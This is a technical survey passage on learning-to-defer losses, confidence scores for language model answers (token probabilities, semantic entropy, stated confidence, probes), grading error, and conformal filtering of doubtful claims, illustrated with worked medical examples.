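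Post-hoc training may also be better where joint training is possible. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that the consistent losses train poor classifiers once a consultation has a fixed cost c. Including the cost adds a term that slightly rewards every label, even the wrong ones. Suppose an input has 100 possible labels, one of them certainly right, and the expert always gets it wrong. With c = 0.5, the ideal share of the probability is 1.5/51, or 2.9%, for the right label and 0.5/51, or 1.0%, for each wrong one. The right label still ranks first, so the loss is consistent, but a network trained on a finite sample can easily mix up shares this close together. On CIFAR-100, even training accuracy fell as the cost rose.

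Narasimhan and colleagues offer two remedies. The first trains without a fixed deferral penalty, estimates the error probabilities of the model and the expert, and adds the penalty c only when comparing them. Changing c therefore requires no retraining. They prove that the loss exceeds the best possible by no more than a multiple of the average errors in these estimates. The second freezes the classifier and trains only the deferral score.

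*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that the post-hoc problem becomes ordinary two-way classification when there is one expert, deferring has no fixed cost, and answers are either right or wrong. If the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, the loss is the same whoever answers, so these cases don't affect the rejector. In the earlier table of ten medical questions, the model and the doctor were both right on questions 1, 3, 4 and 7. That leaves six useful examples, three where only the model was right and three where only the doctor was. If the model and the expert are both good and seldom differ, it will take a very large labelled set to provide enough useful examples. The simplification no longer holds when there is a fixed cost, because deferring a case that both get right wastes money.

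For fixed models, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) instead bases deferral on the ratio of two reweighted versions of the data distribution. One gives more weight to inputs on which the model has a low loss, and the other to inputs on which the expert has a low loss. One version of this method recovers Chow's rule.

### What consistency does not promise

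Consistency means that if the surrogate loss approaches its minimum over all possible functions, the deferral loss also approaches its minimum. Because this is a result about the limit, it does not bound the risk of a system trained on, say, 5,000 examples.

Some results bound the deferral loss in terms of the surrogate loss. For fixed experts with costs between 0 and 1, Montreuil and colleagues prove that if the surrogate loss is within u of its minimum, the deferral loss is within 2√u of the best possible. For this bound to guarantee a deferral loss within one percentage point of the best possible, u must be at most 0.000025. Nobody can check this in practice because the minimum surrogate loss over all functions is unknown.

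The finite-sample results are also relative. For two labels, Mozannar and Sontag bound how much worse a trained classifier and rejector can do than the best pair of the chosen type. Their bound applies to a pair that directly minimises the deferral loss, which they describe as computationally hard to find. Jitkrittum and colleagues bound how far a learned post-hoc rejector falls short of the best rule. Part of their bound shrinks as the validation set grows, but the rest depends on how well the chosen type of rejector can approximate that rule, and more data won't reduce it. A system can satisfy either bound and still be wrong 30% of the time if the best rule is wrong nearly that often.

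An absolute limit on the system's error rate requires a separate test. Once the model and the rejector are fixed, one can run the whole system on fresh labelled cases, count its errors and apply the binomial bound from the previous section. The expert has to answer the deferred cases in the test, and the bound holds later only if the expert remains as accurate.

The deferral loss also averages over everyone. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the moderation of tweets and measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert. When they combined the two by comparing separately trained confidence scores, the gap rose to 0.449. Madras and colleagues had already suggested adding a penalty for such gaps to the loss.

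Consistency also assumes an unrestricted class of functions, and the straight-line classifier shows how much that can matter. A property called realizable H-consistency deals with part of the problem. Here H is the class of functions available for training. If some member of H makes the deferral loss zero, then minimising the surrogate over H must also bring it to zero. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, report that neither Mozannar and Sontag's loss nor the one-vs-all loss has this property. A loss proposed in 2023 does, for the usual types of network:

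−2 log(q_y + 1{m = y} · q_defer).

When the expert is right, the 2023 loss depends only on the sum of the two shares, so it is zero if the model defers with full confidence. Mozannar and Sontag's loss always includes the term −log q_y, which makes the classifier fit examples it will never have to answer. The 2023 work left open whether its loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is. The guarantee for restricted classes still applies only if zero error is achievable, which is unlikely in medicine.

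### Several experts

With several experts, the best rule compares the model with whichever expert is most likely to be right on the input, so adding an expert cannot make the best rule worse. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) derives consistent surrogate losses for this setting, again in a softmax and a one-vs-all version. The softmax version adds a −log q term for every expert who gets the example right.

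Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that systems trained this way do get worse as the number of experts grows. They simulated experts on ImageNet who specialised in different dog breeds. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss.

This happens because the divisor in the ideal shares becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. Suppose the two most likely labels have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. With one expert who is right 90% of the time, their shares differ by 0.7/1.9, or 0.37. With twenty such experts, the difference is 0.7/19, or 0.037. The order is still correct, but the network needs much more data to learn it. The problem arises without any fixed cost, so the earlier remedies don't apply.

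Liu and colleagues' solution is to reward only one expert per example, the one with the highest score among those who were right. The ImageNet error then stayed between 41% and 43% for any number of experts. On Chaoyang, a data set with real human experts, the softmax version still got worse, from 1.2% with two experts to 2.0% with eight, but by less than the old loss, which went from 1.3% to 3.4%. The new loss is consistent only under an extra condition. Roughly, adding the best expert to any group must raise the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding any other expert would.

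*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) extends the guarantees for restricted classes to several experts, both for joint training and for a fixed model. For joint training, the loss with the strongest guarantees is linear in the combined share of the correct options, which are the right label and every expert who chose it.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that all these losses share a fault because they make labels and experts compete for shares of one total. In their analysis of a single training step, if six of eight experts are right, the original softmax loss gives the example seven times its ordinary training weight, so easy examples dominate. Rewarding only the leading expert fixes this but pushes down the scores of other experts who were right, so an expert with a small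 early lead can shut out a specialist who is better on rare cases. The linear loss can find the best option but doesn't estimate how accurate each expert is.

Their own loss keeps the softmax for the labels and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no score. They prove a bound on the excess deferral loss, and this bound doesn't grow with the number of experts if the weight on each expert stays the same. In their tests on three real data sets, it was the only method that beat, on all three, a classifier working alone.

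This separation removes the competition, but also the reason for joint training. Unless the scores share layers of a network, the classifier learns as if there were no experts, and the straight-line classifier in the two-group example would again fit neither group. This doesn't matter for a finished language model, because its answers are fixed and training only has to estimate who is right.

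## Can one number express confidence in a whole text?

A language model gives a probability for every token, but the rejector needs a single score. The most direct way to apply Chow's rule to text is to treat the whole answer as a label and use its probability, which is the product of its token probabilities.

Gupta and colleagues compare this score, in logarithmic form, with two alternatives. For an answer whose tokens have the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the scores are:

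- the sum, log p₁ + … + log pₙ
- the average, which is the sum divided by n
- a quantile, which is the log-probability a chosen fraction of the way up when the tokens are in order from least to most probable. Quantile 0 is the minimum and quantile 0.5 is the median.

Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the answers. Ranking them by the sum gives the same order as ranking by the product, and ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the geometric mean (the nth root of the product). Here are three fictitious answers to medical questions, with the logarithms turned back into probabilities.

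| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 tokens at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: 40 tokens at 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| C: 39 tokens at 0.99, one name at 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Each score gives a different ranking. The product puts A first and C last. The geometric mean and the minimum both put B first, but the geometric mean puts C ahead of A and the minimum does the reverse. The median puts C first.

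Suppose the name in answer C is a drug name. With a threshold of 0.92 on the geometric mean, the patient would receive answer C but not answer A. The drug name's log-probability of −1.6 lowers the average over 40 tokens by only 0.04, because the drug name has the same weight as "the" or "patient", and it has no effect on the median.

The product does reflect the doubtful name, but it also ranks B below A, although B has the higher probability at every token. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. At 0.98 per token, a 200-token answer has a product of about 0.02. Because of this length bias, a threshold on the product withholds long answers whether or not they are good.

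Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on translations from French by a small model, FLAN-T5 Base. The sum gave the lowest scores to long translations. The average over-corrected for length and gave the lowest scores to short ones, probably because the model's token probabilities tended to rise as a text went on. Length was still somewhat informative, since the longest translations often repeated themselves and deserved a low score.

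No fixed quantile worked everywhere either. Gupta and colleagues judged each score by the quality of a cascade that sends low-scoring cases to a larger model, averaged over all deferral rates. On trivia questions, the sum and the minimum were both 13% worse than deferring at random, while the 0.4 quantile was 5% better. On questions in Swahili, the sum and the minimum beat random deferral by 10% and 7%, and the 0.4 quantile was 9% worse. (Rules that learn from several quantiles at once belong with the deferral of texts, below.)

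Dividing by length has little theory behind it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that it amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes roughly true. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) concludes that dividing by length reduces length bias but doesn't remove it.

### Confidence in a wording and confidence in a claim

All these scores measure the model's confidence in its wording. Synonyms such as "Glandular fever" and "Infectious mononucleosis" split the probability of one diagnosis between them, so an answer can have a low score just because there are many good ways to say it.

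The minimum token probability has the same weakness. A token with probability 0.2 may be a drug name that the model is guessing, or an opening "However" where four other words would have worked as well.

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to measure uncertainty about meanings instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. It works as follows:

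1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues take ten, plus one at a low temperature, which is the answer they mark as right or wrong.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. With P(c) for the total of group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups.

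The entropy is zero if all the samples mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings, so the system abstains when the entropy is high. If the token probabilities are unavailable, P(c) can be the share of samples in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this counting version works about as well. It also avoids length bias from the token probabilities.

Suppose ten samples for the sore throat contain "glandular fever" three times, "infectious mononucleosis" twice, "mono" once, "viral pharyngitis" three times and "tonsillitis" once. Treating every wording as different gives an entropy of 1.50. The first three terms mean the same thing, so grouping by meaning gives groups of six, three and one, and the entropy drops to 0.90.

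The grouping can go wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their model's judgements by hand and found about 93% correct on one question set and 96% on another. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when a television service launched, and some samples gave the year while others gave the exact day. The method put them in different groups, which raised the entropy of a correct answer.

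The formula also leaves out the answer the user will see. If nine of ten samples mean glandular fever but the released answer is "viral pharyngitis", the entropy is only 0.33, so the system accepts the answer even though it differs from most of the samples.

Self-consistency is a simpler measure computed from the same samples. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines it as the relative frequency of the most common answer, which is 6/10 in the example. If the other four samples named four different diseases, self-consistency would still be 6/10, but the entropy would rise to 1.23. For multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems, it needs no second model because a program can check whether two answers match.

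### Asking the model or reading its hidden states

Asking the model for the probability that its answer is right takes less computation. This stated confidence needs only a few extra tokens and works through any company's interface. A variant called P(True) uses the probability the model gives to the reply "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues first show the model its ten sampled answers, so their version takes as much computation as sampling.

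*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of eleven models on six question sets. The models were overconfident on average, with a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easy science questions.

Overconfidence doesn't harm a threshold if the scores rank the answers correctly, but the ranking gets worse if confidence doesn't fall on harder questions. Michael and colleagues tested whether it does by asking models to guess a person's age at death, given their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Mortality tables give the true probability. For the one-year margin, the probability they stated averaged 34%, while the true figure was under 10%.

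They also calculated how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 1 means, roughly, that stated confidence stays the same as the task gets harder, and a slope of 0 means that it falls as fast as the chance of success. The slope averaged 0.73 for six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One older chat model, Claude Haiku 3, had a slope of 0.996. All eleven models are at least a generation old. Also, the question itself shows how hard the task is here, which is rare in medicine.

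A small model's stated confidence can be almost useless for ranking its answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 4B gave the top rating to 97.7% of its answers, although only 57% were right. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score.

The same model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, were much more informative. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is right. Running it adds almost no computation, but training it requires answers already marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces rarely provide.

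| Score | Extra computation per question | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, average or quantile | none | token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | about ten more answers | a model that compares meanings |
| Self-consistency | several more answers | a way to match answers |
| Stated confidence | a few tokens | none |
| Probe | almost none | hidden states and marked answers |

### How well the scores rank answers

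Most comparisons use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The earlier table of ten medical questions has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81.

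Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from 2023 on five question sets, with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when it was trained on a different question set from the one used in the test.

Sampling several answers does not always give a much better confidence score than using one. Yang and colleagues tested how well different scores predicted whether the newer Qwen3 4B model could solve a mathematics problem in at least one of five attempts. They used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives solvable and unsolvable problems equal weight. The minimum token probability of a single answer scored 0.76, compared with 0.78 for self-consistency and 0.75 for semantic entropy, which both used five answers.

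Some published rankings of confidence scores are unreliable because the marking is also biased by length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) compared eight scores under seven automatic marking methods. Common methods that count words shared with a reference answer favour short answers, as does sequence probability, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Under such marking, even answer length was a competitive confidence score. Marking by a language model matched human judgement better, and under it length ranked last.

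### Answers that are wrong every time

If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten samples may repeat it. The semantic entropy is then zero, just as it is when all ten samples give the same correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and doesn't help with consistent ones.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model makes consistently. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer. Across two question sets and four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The second range is low partly because the definition selects wrong answers with little variation, while the right answers they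 are compared with may vary more.

Other scores don't fail by definition, but they also got worse. Probes trained and tested on the same question set dropped from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of their mistakes.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models tend to have different misconceptions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states as well, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93.

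A few errors of this kind can make a strict error target impossible to meet. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right. The samples agree completely for 400 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so these 440 share the best possible score. Even if the score ranked all the other answers perfectly, no threshold could bring the error rate below 40/740, or 5.4%. A user with a 5% target would therefore get no answers, even though the AUROC would be 0.90.

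Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real models in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three question sets, one of general trivia and two medical or biomedical. On trivia, semantic entropy beat a correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B, with an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.813. For Qwen3 4B, the probe did better, with 0.888 against 0.844, because many of that model's wrong answers had an entropy of zero. The probe, which used only the hidden states for the question, gave those answers a wide range of scores.

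With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, none of the entropy scores brought the error rate down to 15% except at negligible coverage. When Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for strict targets, the error rate on new questions was well above those targets. This was partly because their procedure chose the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set, which left no margin for chance. With one of the tests described earlier, the model would have answered fewer questions or none, because a poor score reduces coverage but does not invalidate the test's error guarantee.

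Phillips and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that combines entropy and the probe's output into one score. The combined score ranked answers better on all three question sets, averaged over the models, and in most cases the error rate also came closer to the target. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical set, where the probe was unreliable. They fitted the regression on the same examples as the probe, which makes the result look slightly too good.

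### Scores for reasoning models

A reasoning model considers and discards several solutions within one answer, so its stated confidence may already reflect some of the information that resampling would provide. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, comparing stated confidence, self-consistency and the plain average of the two. The table gives the AUROC in each field.

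| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining self-consistency and stated confidence over two samples did better than using either score alone over eight. With two samples, self-consistency can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many ties that stated confidence can break. Using two samples instead of eight also saves considerable computation, because Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each sample. Averages across fields hide some failures, such as law questions, where stated confidence reached only 0.574 with one sample and 0.594 with eight.

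Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration improves as the chain of thought unfolds. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of slow reasoning to imitate. However, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning raised small models' confidence more than their accuracy on problems designed as traps.

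The effect of reasoning on calibration also depends on the score. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Without reasoning, sequence probability was the best-calibrated of three scores in 13 of 16 settings. With reasoning, its calibration usually got worse, and agreement between samples was the best-calibrated score in 13 of 16. Sequence probability probably gets worse because the final answer copies the conclusion of the chain of thought, so its tokens have a high probability whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

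### When one number is enough

For a short answer that is either right or wrong, one number is enough in principle. The proof of the best rule for a classifier applies whether the output is a label or a sentence. The difficulty is estimating the expected loss. The merged scores of Phillips and colleagues and of Del and colleagues are still single numbers, yet they usually beat the scores they combine, so the problem was with those component scores rather than with using one number.

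Different decisions also need different confidence estimates. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence once before reasoning and once after. The first number estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, which helps decide whether to start an attempt that needs a lot of compute. The second estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right, and a rejector needs this estimate to decide whether to release the answer.

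Suppose a long explanation of an illness makes twenty claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is only 36%, so a system that requires a flawless text will probably withhold it, even though on average nineteen of the claims are correct. A system that uses the average confidence per claim, which is 95%, will release the text with about one error in it. Both numbers are accurate, but you can't tell from either one which claim is doubtful, and estimating them more accurately wouldn't help.

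Farquhar and colleagues therefore scored each claim separately in longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy over a claim's questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true, but this method required several new answers for every claim.

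## What counts as an error in a free-text answer?

A guarantee of "at most 5% errors" depends on the loss ℓ, the rule used to mark the calibration answers. A classifier's answer is wrong if it differs from the correct label, but free text can be marked by several plausible rules, which can give different results for the same answer. The binomial tests described earlier only count the marks, so they can't detect a bad marking rule.

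Suppose a patient asks what causes glandular fever. The marker's reference answer is "The Epstein–Barr virus causes glandular fever." The model writes: "The cause of glandular fever is the Epstein–Barr virus. It spreads mainly through saliva. Antibiotics shorten the illness." The first two claims are true. The third is false, because antibiotics don't work against viruses. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

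| Marking rule | Loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | The wording differs from the reference |
| The answer must entail the reference | 0 | The answer names the right virus |
| The reference must entail the answer | 1 | The reference doesn't mention saliva or antibiotics |
| Share of false claims | 1/3 | One claim in three is false |
| Grading by another model | 0 or 1 | The result depends on the grader's instructions |

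A grading model told to check only the cause will probably pass this answer, but one told to look for bad medical advice should fail it.

Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead requires the answer to entail the reference. If the reference places Sodom and Gomorrah in the book of Genesis, the more specific answer "Genesis 19" passes. This rule checks for the expected information but doesn't catch false additions, such as the sentence about antibiotics. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) reverses the direction and requires the reference to support every claim in the answer. The reference must then be broad, and the paper suggests using relevant Wikipedia pages or even everything Google can find. With a medical textbook as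 the reference, the claim about saliva would pass and only the one about antibiotics would fail. This rule doesn't catch omissions, so an empty answer always passes.

### Selective Generation

Lee and colleagues carry selective classification over to text by replacing exact match with entailment. For a question x with reference y and generated answer G(x), they limit

P(G(x) does not entail y | the system answers).

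They call this the false discovery rate with respect to entailment, but it is the selective risk under another name. Given enough human marks, they can apply Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold search directly. Since human marks are expensive, they also propose a version that uses fewer of them:

1. People mark some of the answers according to whether they entail the reference.
2. An existing entailment classifier scores each answer by 1 minus the probability that it contradicts the reference.
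3. The human marks determine a cut-off for this score. The cut-off limits false passes, wrong answers that the classifier marks as right, to a chosen share of the accepted answers.
4. The classifier marks a larger set of answers that nobody has checked.
5. The search for a confidence threshold uses both sets, with an error bound that allows for the classifier's mistakes.

The score in step 2 is more lenient than the definition, because an answer can avoid contradicting the reference without entailing it. Lee and colleagues are similarly lenient in one of their published examples. The reference gives 25 December 2008 as the release date of the film about Benjamin Button. The model's answer gives only the year and gets the film's title wrong, yet they list it as correct. It is an error by their definition, because a year doesn't entail a full date.

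The bound in step 5 comes from an identity that holds for any grader. Measured as shares of the accepted answers,

true error rate = answers graded wrong + false passes − false fails,

where a false fail is a right answer that the grader marks as wrong. Lee and colleagues put an upper limit on each of the first two terms and a lower limit on the third, and divide the failure probability δ among them. They assume i.i.d. examples. They also divide δ by the number of search rounds, so the earlier objection to that search applies here too.

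The experiments used questions that people had typed into Google, with a target risk of 25% and δ = 2%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the system answered 73% of the questions, and 16% of those answers were wrong. With the much weaker Alpaca-7B, it answered 32%, and 7% of those were wrong. Both error rates are far below 25%, which suggests that the bound was loose and the systems abstained more than necessary. When answers were marked by exact match, the search never certified the target for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 100 random splits of the data.

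Using unmarked answers reduced human work only modestly. People marked about 4,600 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,400 from Alpaca-7B. Three quarters of the marks available for calibration, combined with 10,000 unmarked answers, gave similar average coverage to all the marks alone, which gave 75% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 30% for Alpaca-7B. Both models are now obsolete, but the way of accounting for grader error is still useful.

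### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers and a grader marks 50 of them, or 5%, as wrong. Of the 950 that pass, 30 are also wrong, which is 3% of all released answers. If the grader was right about all 50, then 80 answers are wrong and the true risk is 8%. If 20 of the 50 were correct, the true risk is 6%. Someone who doesn't know how many correct answers the grader marked as wrong has to assume 8%.

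In the 8% case the grader marked 97% of the answers correctly, but it missed 30 of the 80 wrong ones. A grader can therefore agree with human markers on most answers and still miss a large share of the errors. To meet a 5% target with 3% false passes, the system would have to bring the graded error rate down to 2%. Estimating the false passes requires human marks, because grading more answers by machine only makes the estimate of the graded error rate more precise.

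The false-pass rate must also be measured on the accepted answers alone. If 30 of 1,000 answers are false passes and the system accepts only 500, all 30 could be among those 500, which would make the rate 6% rather than 3%. This is a realistic worry if the grader and the answering model tend to make the same mistakes, because the answers that both get wrong are likely to have high confidence scores. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating false passes from the human-marked answers that the system would accept.

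*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also lets the grading model abstain. It uses human marks to set a threshold on the model's uncertainty so that, with probability 1 − δ, at most a fraction α of the model's verdicts are wrong. With α = 3%, false passes and false fails together make up at most 3% of the graded cases. A human still needs to mark the ungraded cases, because leaving them out would exclude the answers that are hardest to grade.

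For code, running the program can replace judging entailment. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) replaces the reference answer with automatically generated unit tests, which are small checks of what the program does. A program with a bug is still counted as correct if no test triggers the bug.

Human annotators also make mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto checked every claim themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier factuality labels.

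### Deleting doubtful claims

Instead of withholding a whole answer because of one bad sentence, a system can withhold the sentence. Mohri and Hashimoto's method does this with a conformal threshold:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. The most promising one came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim.
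3. People mark each claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, the method finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning that no false claim scores at or above it.
5. The method sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
6. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

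Suppose the answer about glandular fever also makes a fourth claim, which is true, that fatigue can last for months. The claim about the virus appears in all five extra samples, the one about saliva in four, the one about antibiotics in two and the one about fatigue in one. The lowest threshold that removes the false claim about antibiotics is three samples, which also removes the true claim about fatigue. If all five samples recommended antibiotics, no threshold could remove that claim without deleting the whole answer.

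With 99 calibration answers and α = 10%, step 5 picks the 90th threshold. If the new answer is exchangeable with the other 99, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case the released text contains no false claim. The claims within an answer don't have to be independent, because each answer contributes only one threshold.

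The guarantee is that, on average, at most one released text in ten contains any false claim, which is much stricter than allowing one claim in ten to be false. The average is over calibration sets as well as questions, so the error rate for a particular calibration set can be higher. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into halves for calibration and testing, the share of texts without a false claim had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

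"False" here means false according to the marker. If the marker misses false claims in 3% of the released texts, a guarantee that at least 90% of those texts contain no false claims drops to 87%.

### How much text is left

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three sets. Only 25–30% of its short biographies were free of false claims. Deleting about half the claims raised that share to about 80%. On search questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, and deleting a tenth had a similar effect on mathematics problems.

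Stricter targets can leave very little text. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that search for documents several times before answering, using what they find to write the next query. They tested two models on three question sets. With a 95% target, 95.8–97.2% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claims, compared with 56–76% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4–31% of the claims, and 10–51% of the answers had any text left.

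Empty answers count as successes in these figures. In every case, 2.8–4.2% of all answers contained an unsupported claim, which only non-empty answers can do. In the most severe case, only 9.7% of answers had any text left, so between 29% and 43% of the texts a user would see contained an unsupported claim. The 95% guarantee held, but it doesn't limit the selective risk.

A small calibration set contributed to the loss of text. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time. The rank of the answer that set the threshold was 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, so the worst calibration answer set it. The same model wrote the answers and marked the claims, so the true error rates may be higher.

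A better score keeps more of the text. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) trained a combination of four scores on medical questions. With a 90% target, the combination kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for the sample-counting score. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and marked the claims, and many of the references were also written by a model.

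They also propose setting the guarantee level separately for each question. When they asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% guarantee meant removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Their method picks a level for each question that should preserve at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level with the text. On the medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated, so texts labelled 70% were free of unsupported claims about 70% of the time. The user then has to decide whether a text with a 63% chance of being free of errors is worth reading.

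A single threshold is also more reliable for some subjects than for others. In Cherian and colleagues' test on biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto's method was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. Varying the threshold with the page's popularity corrected this by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

A text may also contain only true claims and still be useless. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether the filtered text still contained enough correct information to answer the question. They found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative texts. Scoring the claims with a larger model won't necessarily help, since small entailment models did as well as language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

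Deletion can make an answer more dangerous. Suppose the model writes that most people recover from glandular fever within weeks, but that they should avoid contact sports because the spleen may rupture. If the warning has a low score, the filter will delete it and leave only the reassurance. The remaining text has no false claim, so its loss is zero.

### Claims that depend on one another

An answer might claim that a child weighs 20 kg, that the dose is 15 mg per kg, and that the child should therefore take 300 mg. If the filter deletes the second claim, the third may still be true, but the reader can no longer check it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) argues that judging claims separately works for biographies but not for reasoning, where each statement needs support from earlier ones. The conformal guarantee still holds for the filtered text, but it covers only whether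 the remaining claims are true, not whether the argument makes sense.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with this by changing the definition of an error. The method represents the answer as a graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The filter may keep a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim relies on. The guarantee then applies to the remaining argument as a whole. In the dosage example, deleting the second claim would require deleting the third.

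Removing a claim along with every claim that depends on it requires knowing which claims depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* argues that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. It also removes more text. For example, in a ten-step calculation where each step uses the one before, a low score on step three means removing the last eight steps, including the result.

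## Do the risk guarantees hold for complete generated answers?

The tests for classifiers require only a loss for each answer and a confidence score to rank it by. For a written answer, a grading rule gives the loss. The tests count the wrong answers above a confidence threshold, so they work the same way whether an answer is one label or 400 tokens.

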